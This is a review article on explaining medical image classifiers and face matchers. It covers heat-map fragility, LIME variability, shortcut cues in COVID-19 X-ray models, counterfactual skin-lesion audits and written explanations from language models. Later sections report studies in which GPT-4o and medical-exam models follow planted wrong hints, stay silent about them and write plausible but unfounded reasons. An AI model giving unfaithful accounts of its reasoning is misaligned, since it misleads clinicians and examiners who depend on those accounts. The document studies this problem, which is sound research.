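Two images that look identical to a radiologist can produce very different heat maps. Poolpol and colleagues cite two demonstrations of this, one by Zhang and colleagues in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* and one by Dombrowski and colleagues.

A one-pixel model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score depends on the pixel's brightness x like this:

f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x)

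The score is almost a straight line with tiny ripples. Its gradient is 1 + cos(1000x), which is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.00314. Brightening the pixel by less than one level on the usual 256-level scale therefore takes it from strongly highlighted to blank, while the score rises by only 0.003.

The gradient map is accurate at both points because the slope has changed. Similar images with similar scores can therefore have different explanations, which readers may not expect. Integrated gradients avoids this problem in the example because the value it assigns to the single pixel must equal the change in f from the baseline, which is almost the same at both points. In a real image, the total is equally stable, but the way the method divides it among thousands of pixels can still change.

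An attacker who can edit an image could use this weakness to hide what a network relies on. These demonstrations establish that fragile maps exist, but not how often a clinic would see one, because an attacker searches for the most damaging change, while ordinary scanner noise is random. Researchers could estimate that frequency by repeating scans or adding realistic noise to them.

### Reruns of LIME

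Grad-CAM and integrated gradients give the same map each time for the same image and network, but LIME samples randomly, so its results can vary between runs for images as well as patient records. Chowdhury and Dubey cite their earlier work, which found that LIME's results varied substantially between runs on MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease. In that work, they merged the results of many runs into one map.

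Showing only the top five segments can make this variation look worse. Suppose the fifth and sixth segments have true weights of 0.050 and 0.048, and each run estimates them with independent, normally distributed errors of about 0.010. The sixth will then rank above the fifth in about 44% of runs. The clinician would see a segment appear and disappear between runs, although the estimated weights had changed only slightly. Merging runs makes this less frequent, but it also hides that the two segments were nearly tied.

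Explanations can also vary with how the software divides the image into segments, and this variation won't show up in reruns that use the same segments. Chowdhury and Dubey compared four segmentation algorithms and found that the choice of algorithm changed which explanations the explanation methods could find. SLIC and Voronoi make segments of fairly even size, while Watershed and Felzenszwalb follow the image more closely and can make some segments much larger than others.

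The choice of segmentation method also changed how concise an explanation appeared. Explanations using Watershed and Felzenszwalb seemed more compact because they had fewer segments, but in the examples shown those segments covered more of the image. Five segments could cover 5% of one image and 30% of another. Chowdhury and Dubey ran LIME ten times per image with each kind of segment but averaged the scores. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of the effect of the segments than of how often LIME would highlight a different part of the same cell.

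## Whether explanations reveal that a model uses the wrong cue

One of the main reasons to explain a medical classifier is to catch shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on the disease. Researchers have found shortcuts in real systems, though often without any explanation method. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes networks for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Researchers discovered this by analysing subgroups of patients. Others compared the outputs of an approved skin-cancer system before and after they applied the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin, and found that the system reacted to the ink. Explanations are useful here if they find shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for.

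### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of the X-ray

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset, built in the usual way, combined 408 positive X-rays from a collection of journal figures and website images with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis. Their second dataset seemed less prone to this problem because all its X-rays came from one region of Spain.

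They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. In the later version of the study in DeGrave's thesis, the main networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from their training dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop.

The drop could have occurred even if the model relied on signs of disease, because the positive X-rays from journals might have shown obvious disease while some Spanish patients had tested positive with clear lungs. To check this, the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained.

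They then made heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows that journals had added, and the edges of the image. On one positive X-ray, the map marked only the diaphragm.

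Next, they trained a generative network, CycleGAN, to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but also the letters marking left or right and the brightness of the image borders. CycleGAN learned from the X-rays and not from the classifiers, so its changes show which cues a classifier could use. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that the altered images typically fooled the original classifiers. The classifiers therefore used something CycleGAN had changed, but that could have been the cloudiness of the lungs.

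The strongest evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they show, this multiplied the odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280 (a decrease of 5.63). To allow for the effect of pasting, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, only four of these had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

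The heat maps were still useful because the researchers could use them to decide what to edit. Few people would have thought to test the shoulders without them. The letters were easier to suspect, since an earlier study had found that pneumonia networks used text on X-rays.

Heat maps can also give false reassurance. DeGrave notes that developers of COVID-19 systems published only one to three maps each, too few to reveal much. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a network by Bassi and Attux whose maps matched the areas radiologists consider important, but tests on other data still pointed to bias in the dataset.

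Testing a model at another hospital can also fail to reveal that it uses the wrong cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients from the front, a classifier could use the beam's direction as a shortcut and still pass the test at the second hospital.

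### Planted cues

When a map marked a letter or an arrow, the COVID-19 researchers could recognise it as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a wrong cue when users don't know what to look for. The training images were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dogs. The researchers planted one of three cues in them: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

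They then checked whether each network had learned the cue by adding it to images that the network had put in other classes and counting how many moved to the cue's class. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue. They therefore knew which networks relied on a cue before they looked at any explanation.

The table gives the similarity between heat maps for hand X-rays, where 1 means identical. The "ideal" map marks the tag and nothing else.

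| Comparison | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged X-ray, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tagged X-ray, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against sound network, untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag reasonably well when the X-ray contained it and the network relied on it (first row), but they also tended to mark the tag when the network barely used it (second row). On the dog photographs, input gradients even came closer to the ideal map for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network, as in the COVID-19 study, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut.

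The third row represents a user who has only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to reveal the fault here. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, because the two networks' maps look much alike. For the other methods, similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. That difference doesn't necessarily help the user, because two sound networks can also produce different maps, as happened in the retraining tests on chest X-rays. A map also can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

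*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It also compares explanations from networks with and without a planted cue, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. If so, the explanations contain information about the fault, but a hospital with one network and no fault-free copy to compare it with might still be unable to use it.

All the heat-map methods struggled with the blurred background, as did TCAV, which tests whether a network responds to a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as hospital tags. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these images from others, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only medical concepts, such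 as the wrist or the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and sound networks.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings:

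| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. The heat maps lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 would not stop anyone from deploying it. Radiologists might do better on X-rays, where they know what belongs in the image.

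### Cues without a location

Some cues in an X-ray are spread over the whole image, like fine skin texture in a face. Suppose a network's score is the average brightness of the X-ray. Every pixel has the same gradient, so a gradient map is one uniform colour. Integrated gradients with a black baseline instead produces a copy of the X-ray, strongest on the bright bones. Both maps are faithful, because each correctly describes how the pixels affect the score. But a radiologist who saw the second map would probably conclude that the network relied specifically on the bones.

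Sharpness causes a similar problem. It depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, so a network that measures it will respond most to edges, and its map may trace the outlines of the ribs and heart. The blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment was in the background, but blurring removes detail and leaves nothing there for a reader to notice.

These cues occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to look for one kind of shortcut each, then tested whether these "detectives" could tell positive from negative COVID-19 X-rays. An AUROC clearly different from 0.5 means that the shortcut exists in the data. The paper found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

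This approach tests the data rather than explaining a model, so developers can use it to find potential shortcuts before training. It doesn't show whether a particular model uses a shortcut, and a clean result covers only the cues that someone built a detective for. Software for checking X-ray collections, such as the tool in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, can also help developers find problems with patient positioning or text before training.

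### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image can show a change in overall tone or texture that a heat map can't. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps, and the other three came from academic research or copied the design of a competition winner. The audit had five steps:

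1. Train a generator for each classifier. The generator learns to alter a photograph so that it still looks real and resembles the original, but the classifier's output changes.
2. Make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard pairs that fail to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, or that contain visible flaws such as artificial droplets.
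4. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who don't know which version is which. Each says which image looks more like melanoma and describes every difference in their own words.
5. Count how often each difference appears, and whether it appears more in the malignant or the benign versions.

The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection contained ordinary clinical photographs and the other dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The dermatologists examined thousands of generated images.

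| Difference | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for one classifier on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant on clinical photographs |

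Dermatologists themselves use the first two signs, the darkness of a lesion and its number of colours. A heat map would probably not have separated these two, because they occupy the same part of the image. The sign in the last row is the most worrying, because a classifier that treats dark skin as a sign of cancer could give more false alarms for people with darker skin.

Counterfactual images don't show which cues are shortcuts. For example, brown spots aren't in the established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but they can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of the disease. Oh and Jin point out that a faithful explanation describes only the model, so any conclusion about the disease needs other evidence. Agreement with doctors isn't a reliable guide either. The Scanoma app agreed most with the dermatologists about which image looked more malignant, but other classifiers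 were more accurate.

### When the generator changes too much

A generator may change several things at once, and the dermatologists can't tell which of them changed the output. Imagine a classifier that gives 0.7 for a ruler in the photograph and 0.2 for a dark lesion, and calls anything above 0.5 malignant. Suppose doctors mostly place rulers beside dark lesions. A generator that has learned what real photographs look like may then remove the ruler and lighten the lesion together:

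| Ruler | Lesion | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Dark | 0.9 | Malignant |
| Removed | Lightened | 0.0 | Benign |
| Removed | Dark | 0.2 | Benign |
| Present | Lightened | 0.7 | Malignant |

The dermatologists see only the first two rows and report two differences. The last two rows show that only the ruler affected the output, but making those images requires changing one thing at a time.

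DeGrave and colleagues trained the generator to change only features that push the output in the intended direction. This should prevent irrelevant changes, but it wouldn't solve the ruler problem, because lightening the lesion also lowers the score. They also compared the two generated versions with each other instead of with the original photograph, which cancels out flaws that the generator adds to every image but not flaws that appear only in the malignant versions. Those flaws may be part of what changed the classifier's output. Discarding images with visible flaws helps, but subtle flaws can remain.

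They also checked one finding directly by using software to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, without altering anything else, and rerunning the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's output and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm, enough to move a borderline case across the threshold. This is the best evidence in the audit, but the researchers could not test most of the other features this way because no reliable tool could change them separately.

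In one unresolved case, the generated images often had darker surrounding skin, which could reflect a darker skin tone, poor lighting or a different camera setting. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these. Photographing the same patients under different lighting would show how much of the effect comes from the lighting.

The counts are also a poor measure of importance. A feature may appear often because it is common in the photographs, easy for the generator to alter or easy for a dermatologist to see. A classifier could depend heavily on a faint texture that nobody reports. In a later project called DREAM, whose abstract appears in Stanford's *All Publications*, the identified signals left much of the performance studied unexplained. They accounted for about 42% of it in dermatology and only about 15% in radiology.

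### Applying the tests to face matchers

DeGrave and colleagues suggest that their audit would also work for facial recognition. A generator could alter the probe until its similarity score crossed the threshold, and examiners could describe what had changed. The result would be harder to interpret than in dermatology, because the generator could lower the score by turning the probe into a different person, and a good matcher should give a different person a lower score. The auditor would need to restrict the changes to features that don't identify anyone, such as background, lighting or image sharpness.

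Editing the photographs directly may be simpler for these cues. Suppose an impostor pair scores 0.22 with two different backgrounds and 0.31 when both photographs have the same one. With a threshold of 0.30, the shared background has produced a false match. Repeating the background swap on many pairs would show how often this happens. Changing an equally large area of the background in only one photograph would help separate the effect of a shared background from that of editing. The same approach works for blur, which a heat map can't locate. The auditor blurs both photographs by the same amount and counts how many impostor pairs cross the threshold.

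## Written explanations from language models

A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, can explain a match or a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. These can describe things that a heat map can't show, such as a blurred photograph or two ears with the same shape. An examiner can check a sentence about ears against the photographs, but this shows only whether the ears look alike, not whether they affected the verdict.

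### Judging a case or justifying another system's score

Developers use language models either to judge a case and give reasons for the judgment, or to write a justification for a score from a separate matcher or classifier.

If the language model judges the case, the verdict and the reasons come from the same network, so the reasons could be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be. Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, so reasons that come after the verdict can't have produced it, although they may still correctly describe what did. Reasons that come before the verdict, known as a chain of thought, can influence it, but the model might have given the same verdict without them.

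A language model that justifies another system's score has no information about how that system computed it. For example, the hospital-marker model and its swapped version, which relies mainly on the opacity, both give a score of 1.0 to an X-ray that shows the marker and the opacity. A language model that receives this X-ray and the score has the same input in both cases, so its text can't depend on which model produced the score.

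A more capable language model would have the same problem. It would need extra information, such as each model's score after someone erases the marker (0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other). It could then report the difference correctly, but its explanation would be faithful only because of the erasure test.

### When GPT-4o knows the matcher's decision

Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, tested how a matcher's output affects a written explanation. They chose 200 pairs from LFW according to how a matcher called AdaFace had judged them, with 50 pairs for each outcome. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about every pair with three different prompts. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 50:

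| AdaFace's result | Prompt gave AdaFace's score and decision | Prompt gave an unnamed matcher's score | Prompt mentioned no matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected the pair | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| Wrongly accepted the pair | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| Correctly rejected the pair | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correctly accepted the pair | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-4o classified every pair correctly when the prompt mentioned no matcher. When the prompt included AdaFace's decision, GPT-4o also labelled 44 of the 50 false matches as matches.

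GPT-4o's reasons also changed with the prompt. For one false match, it wrote that AdaFace had aligned the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions of the two faces. GPT-4o had no access to AdaFace's calculation, so it had no basis for this claim. With the neutral prompt, it cited differences in eye spacing and nose width as evidence that the same photographs showed two people. An examiner who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that GPT-4o could write the opposite.

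Part of this effect may come from GPT-4o following instructions, because the prompt that named AdaFace also asked it to explain why the images showed the same person. But people would naturally ask for an explanation of a match this way. The perfect score with the neutral prompt is weaker evidence of GPT-4o's ability, because LFW is an old public collection that GPT-4o may have seen in training, and some of AdaFace's errors came from badly cropped photographs.

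Sony and colleagues are more positive about the texts. They argue that GPT-4o's explanations are valuable for explaining face recognition after the fact because they agreed well with human facial analysis, even where AdaFace failed. But this agreement only shows that the explanations are plausible. If AdaFace accepts a pair of images as the same person and GPT-4o correctly explains why the two people are different, the explanation is a useful second opinion but doesn't show why AdaFace accepted the pair.

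### Face comparison on surveillance images

*MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) used harder images: 10,000 pairs, half genuine and half impostor, from IJB-S, a surveillance benchmark with extreme differences in pose. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer "match", "non-match" or "uncertain". One prompt contained only the photographs, another added similarity scores from face matchers, and a third also added the matchers' decisions at a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in 10,000.

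| System | Information besides the photographs | Genuine pairs correct | Impostor pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scores | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | Scores and decisions | 75.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scores and decisions | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Commercial matcher | None | 99.69% | 100% |

The commercial matcher was the most accurate system but gave no reasons. GPT-4o labelled many genuine pairs "uncertain", which is reasonable if one photograph shows little of the face. But it made poor use of the decisions it received from the matchers. One of those matchers, AdaFace, accepted 92.85% of genuine IJB-S pairs at the same false match rate in the 2025 study. GPT-4o would probably have done better on genuine pairs by copying AdaFace's decision.

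The scores and decisions improved the verdicts, but they didn't consistently improve the reasons. In one pair of photographs of the same person, the first shows the face from the side and the second from the front. GPT-4o correctly answered "match" and cited similar noses, jaws and ears, but it also noted that the difference in pose affects how visible the nose is. Sony, Jain and Ross count such reasons as non-verifiable, because nobody can confirm them from the photographs. They report that such reasons were frequent, even with correct verdicts, but give examples instead of a count.

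### A likelihood ratio for texts

Sony, Jain and Ross also proposed a way to score the texts. In forensic science, a likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if two samples come from the same person with how probable it is if they come from different people. Their version treats the written explanation as the evidence:

1. Give GPT-4o or a similar model 13,200 training pairs together with the correct answers, and ask it to explain each pair.
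2. Convert each text into a list of 1,536 numbers with a text-embedding model, and compress the lists while keeping 97% of their variation.
3. Fit one probability distribution, P₀, to the texts about genuine pairs and another, P₁, to the texts about impostor pairs.
4. Convert a new explanation into a compressed list z in the same way, and calculate Λ = P₀(z) / P₁(z).
5. Turn the ratio into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula Λ / (1 + Λ).

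For example, if a new text has a density of 0.06 under P₀ and 0.02 under P₁, the ratio is 3 and the score is 0.75. This means the text is more like explanations of genuine pairs than explanations of impostor pairs.

Sony, Jain and Ross call this score a proxy for reliability, not a measure of faithfulness, because the calculation never uses the photographs. If GPT-4o writes that two people have identical ears when hair covers the ears in both photographs, the text can still score near 1 because it uses the language of a match. The calculation also doesn't test what GPT-4o's verdict depended on.

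The score may mostly reflect the verdict, because the training texts state whether the pair matches and the two distributions could differ mainly in that statement. The results are consistent with this. The silhouette coefficient, which measures how well the texts separate into two groups and has a maximum of 1, was 0.22 when GPT-4o had only the photographs, 0.18 with six matchers' scores, 0.25 with their scores and decisions, and 0.30 with the correct answer. Knowing the answer made the texts easier to separate, but it didn't help GPT-4o see the faces better. Deleting the verdict from each text and recalculating the ratio would show how much the reasons contribute.

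A court or an examiner also shouldn't treat this ratio as evidence in addition to the matcher's score. If GPT-4o had the score when it wrote the text, combining the two would count the score twice.

### Models trained or combined for face explanations

VerLM (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) is a language model trained to explain face comparisons. It generates its explanations from the embeddings that a face network produces for the two images, so it has access to part of what a matcher uses, unlike GPT-4o in the tests above.

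However, VerLM's training doesn't reward it for reporting how those embeddings produce a verdict. Its training texts came from a Llama model, which described each face separately, received the correct answer, and then combined the two descriptions into an explanation. One text about a matching pair describes the only difference as "the level of detail regarding facial hair", which is a difference between Llama's descriptions rather than between the faces. Hannan and colleagues report that human annotators verified the training data, but their paper includes this example.

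Hannan and colleagues evaluated VerLM by how closely its explanations resembled Llama's. VerLM imitated them better than an earlier design called OneDiff, scoring 0.399 compared with 0.323 on METEOR, a common measure of text similarity. They left the evaluation of faithfulness to future work.

In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 200,000 pairs from LFW, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, which are newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma 4 did best, with an equal error rate of 1.30%, compared with 5.57% for MagFace, the best dedicated matcher in the study. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal.

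That comparison probably makes Gemma 4 look better than it is. At a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in 10,000, Gemma 4 rejected 21.4% of genuine pairs and AdaFace rejected 6.1%. In the 2025 study, which also used LFW, AdaFace rejected less than 1% at the same threshold. AdaFace's 6.1% rejection rate barely changed at a looser threshold of one in 1,000, so the software that prepares the images may have cropped the wrong face in some pairs.

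Estrada-Real and colleagues then had two models judge each pair and a third make the final decision. They varied what the third model received, which shows how much the written reasons added:

| Information given to the third model | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Scores | 1.17% |
| Scores and reasons | 1.22% |
| Scores and photographs | 1.08% |
| Scores, photographs and reasons | 1.06% |

The reasons made almost no difference to the best results, which therefore don't suggest that the reasons contain much evidence about identity beyond the score. They could still be faithful, since a faithful reason can repeat information that is already in the score.

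The researchers assessed the explanations by inspecting selected difficult cases, and some of the explanations were useful. In one genuine pair, a photograph contained a second face. Two models wrote that the pair showed a man and a woman, which suggests that they had compared the wrong face. An operator could test this by cropping out the extra face and running the comparison again. In a false match, the models supported the wrong verdict with accurate descriptions of features that the two people shared, but those features were too common to establish identity.

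### Planted hints in medical questions

Researchers have tested written explanations more directly in medicine, although *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in evaluating clinical reasoning. It identifies *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) as the closest existing solution. In that study, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave three commercial models the same 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and then added a hint that named a wrong answer, such as "The correct answer is option B".

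| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Fall in accuracy with the wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 65 points | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 69 points | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 74 points | 85% | Almost never |

The hint was the only change to the question and it changed most of the answers, yet two of the models almost never mentioned it. This is strong evidence that the stated reasons were unfaithful. The software that searched for mentions could have missed subtle ones, but probably not enough to alter the result. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but still followed it.

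The same study found a favourable result when the researchers showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then asked one with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. None of them mentioned the pattern in their reasons, but there was nothing to report because they had hardly used it.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models used the facts they cited. Each reasoning step had to quote a phrase from the question. The researchers replaced that phrase in the question with a redaction mark and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these redactions changed the answer.

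This figure is harder to interpret because exam questions often contain several clues. One question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, all of which fit Chediak–Higashi syndrome. A model could use every clue and still give the same answer when one is removed, just as a face matcher can recognise a face with one eye hidden. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

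They also conclude that redactions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their figures don't support this. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. For ChatGPT-5, the published figures imply shares of about 33% and 5%. But ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so these shares amount to about 2.6 improvements and 4.6 losses per round of redaction. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

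### Altered findings and corrupted reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in medical exam questions, for example by replacing "acute" with "chronic" or reversing whether a patient had a fever. On average across 11 open models, the written reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. In one example, the question asked about preventing chronic mountain sickness, but Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug as before.

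The 72.9% figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. If the model's answer didn't depend on the changed detail, reasoning that leaves the detail out may be faithful. Llama's reasoning about the wrong form of the illness is a clearer fault, because it misstates the question.

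Xu and colleagues also deleted, replaced or reordered steps in the models' written reasoning, or cut it short, and had each model continue from the damaged version. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero, and 11 of the models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. Among nine open models, asking for reasoning instead of a direct answer changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points. These results suggest that the models mostly didn't need the written reasoning. They don't prove that the models ignored it, because a model could have repaired the damage by working through the question again.

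Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" if it misdescribes what drove the answer. In the hospital-marker example, a sentence written after the score could correctly name the marker, which would make it decorative but faithful. The corruption test can detect decorative reasoning, but only a test that changes the marker can show whether the sentence describes the model correctly.

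Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger and newer models may depend more on what they write. The study included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers didn't save the reasoning these two models wrote about the altered questions.

### Removing or swapping the image

An explanation that cites a shadow on an X-ray can't be faithful if the model's answer doesn't depend on that X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, replacing each X-ray with one that made the opposite answer correct. Four systems kept about half of the answers they had got right, although those answers were now wrong. Another model answered "yes" whatever the image showed.

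A model's fluent description of an X-ray may also be a paraphrase of text in the prompt. In *ModaLens* (2026), a model answered 93.1% of questions correctly when given both the X-ray and a written report on it, and 91.3% when given only the report.

Other models depend much more on the image. *PathoJev* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter pathology model that lost between 6.7 and 35.5 percentage points of accuracy on seven of eight benchmarks when the images were missing. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that every model tested without images did worse, by up to 19.6 points. These losses are a good sign, but they show only that the image affected the answers. A model could still base its answer on the hospital marker in the image and write an explanation that describes the lung.

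*Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) tests two medical image models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, by combining images with edited reasoning. The test changes details in the models' reasoning, such as the side or severity of a finding, and checks whether the answer follows the edit. If the edited reasoning places a shadow in the right lung and the model still answers "left", that part of the reasoning probably didn't determine the answer. If the answer does change, the model used the written reasoning, but researchers would still need to change the image separately to show that the reasoning came from the X-ray.

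## What explanations do to the people who read them

The tests so far have compared explanations with the models they explain. Hospitals and police forces also need to know how an explanation affects the person who reads it. A useful explanation helps the reader accept the model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, so an experiment must include both kinds of output.

### Why average accuracy isn't enough

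*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect output from an AI system, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. For example, a doctor over-relies on a model by accepting its wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

An explanation can raise average accuracy and over-reliance together. Suppose a model advises doctors on 100 X-rays and is right about 80 of them:

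| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors correct when the model is right (80 cases) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Doctors correct when the model is wrong (20 cases) | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
| Total correct | 76 | 82 |

With the explanation, doctors make six more correct diagnoses overall, but their errors on the 20 cases with wrong advice rise from 8 to 14. They agree with the model more often, which raises their overall accuracy because the model is usually right, but they haven't become better at judging it. At these rates, the explanation would lower average accuracy if the model were wrong in more than a third of cases. A hospital therefore can't assume that a benefit found with an accurate model will carry over to a model that performs worse on its patients.

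In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall measure of appropriate reliance improved, but according to the paper, this isn't evidence that participants could tell good advice from bad.

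Some experiments can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so any increase in agreement counted as an improvement.

### Heat maps of a biased model

Regulators have hoped that clinicians would notice a faulty model by looking at its explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

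Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
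| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

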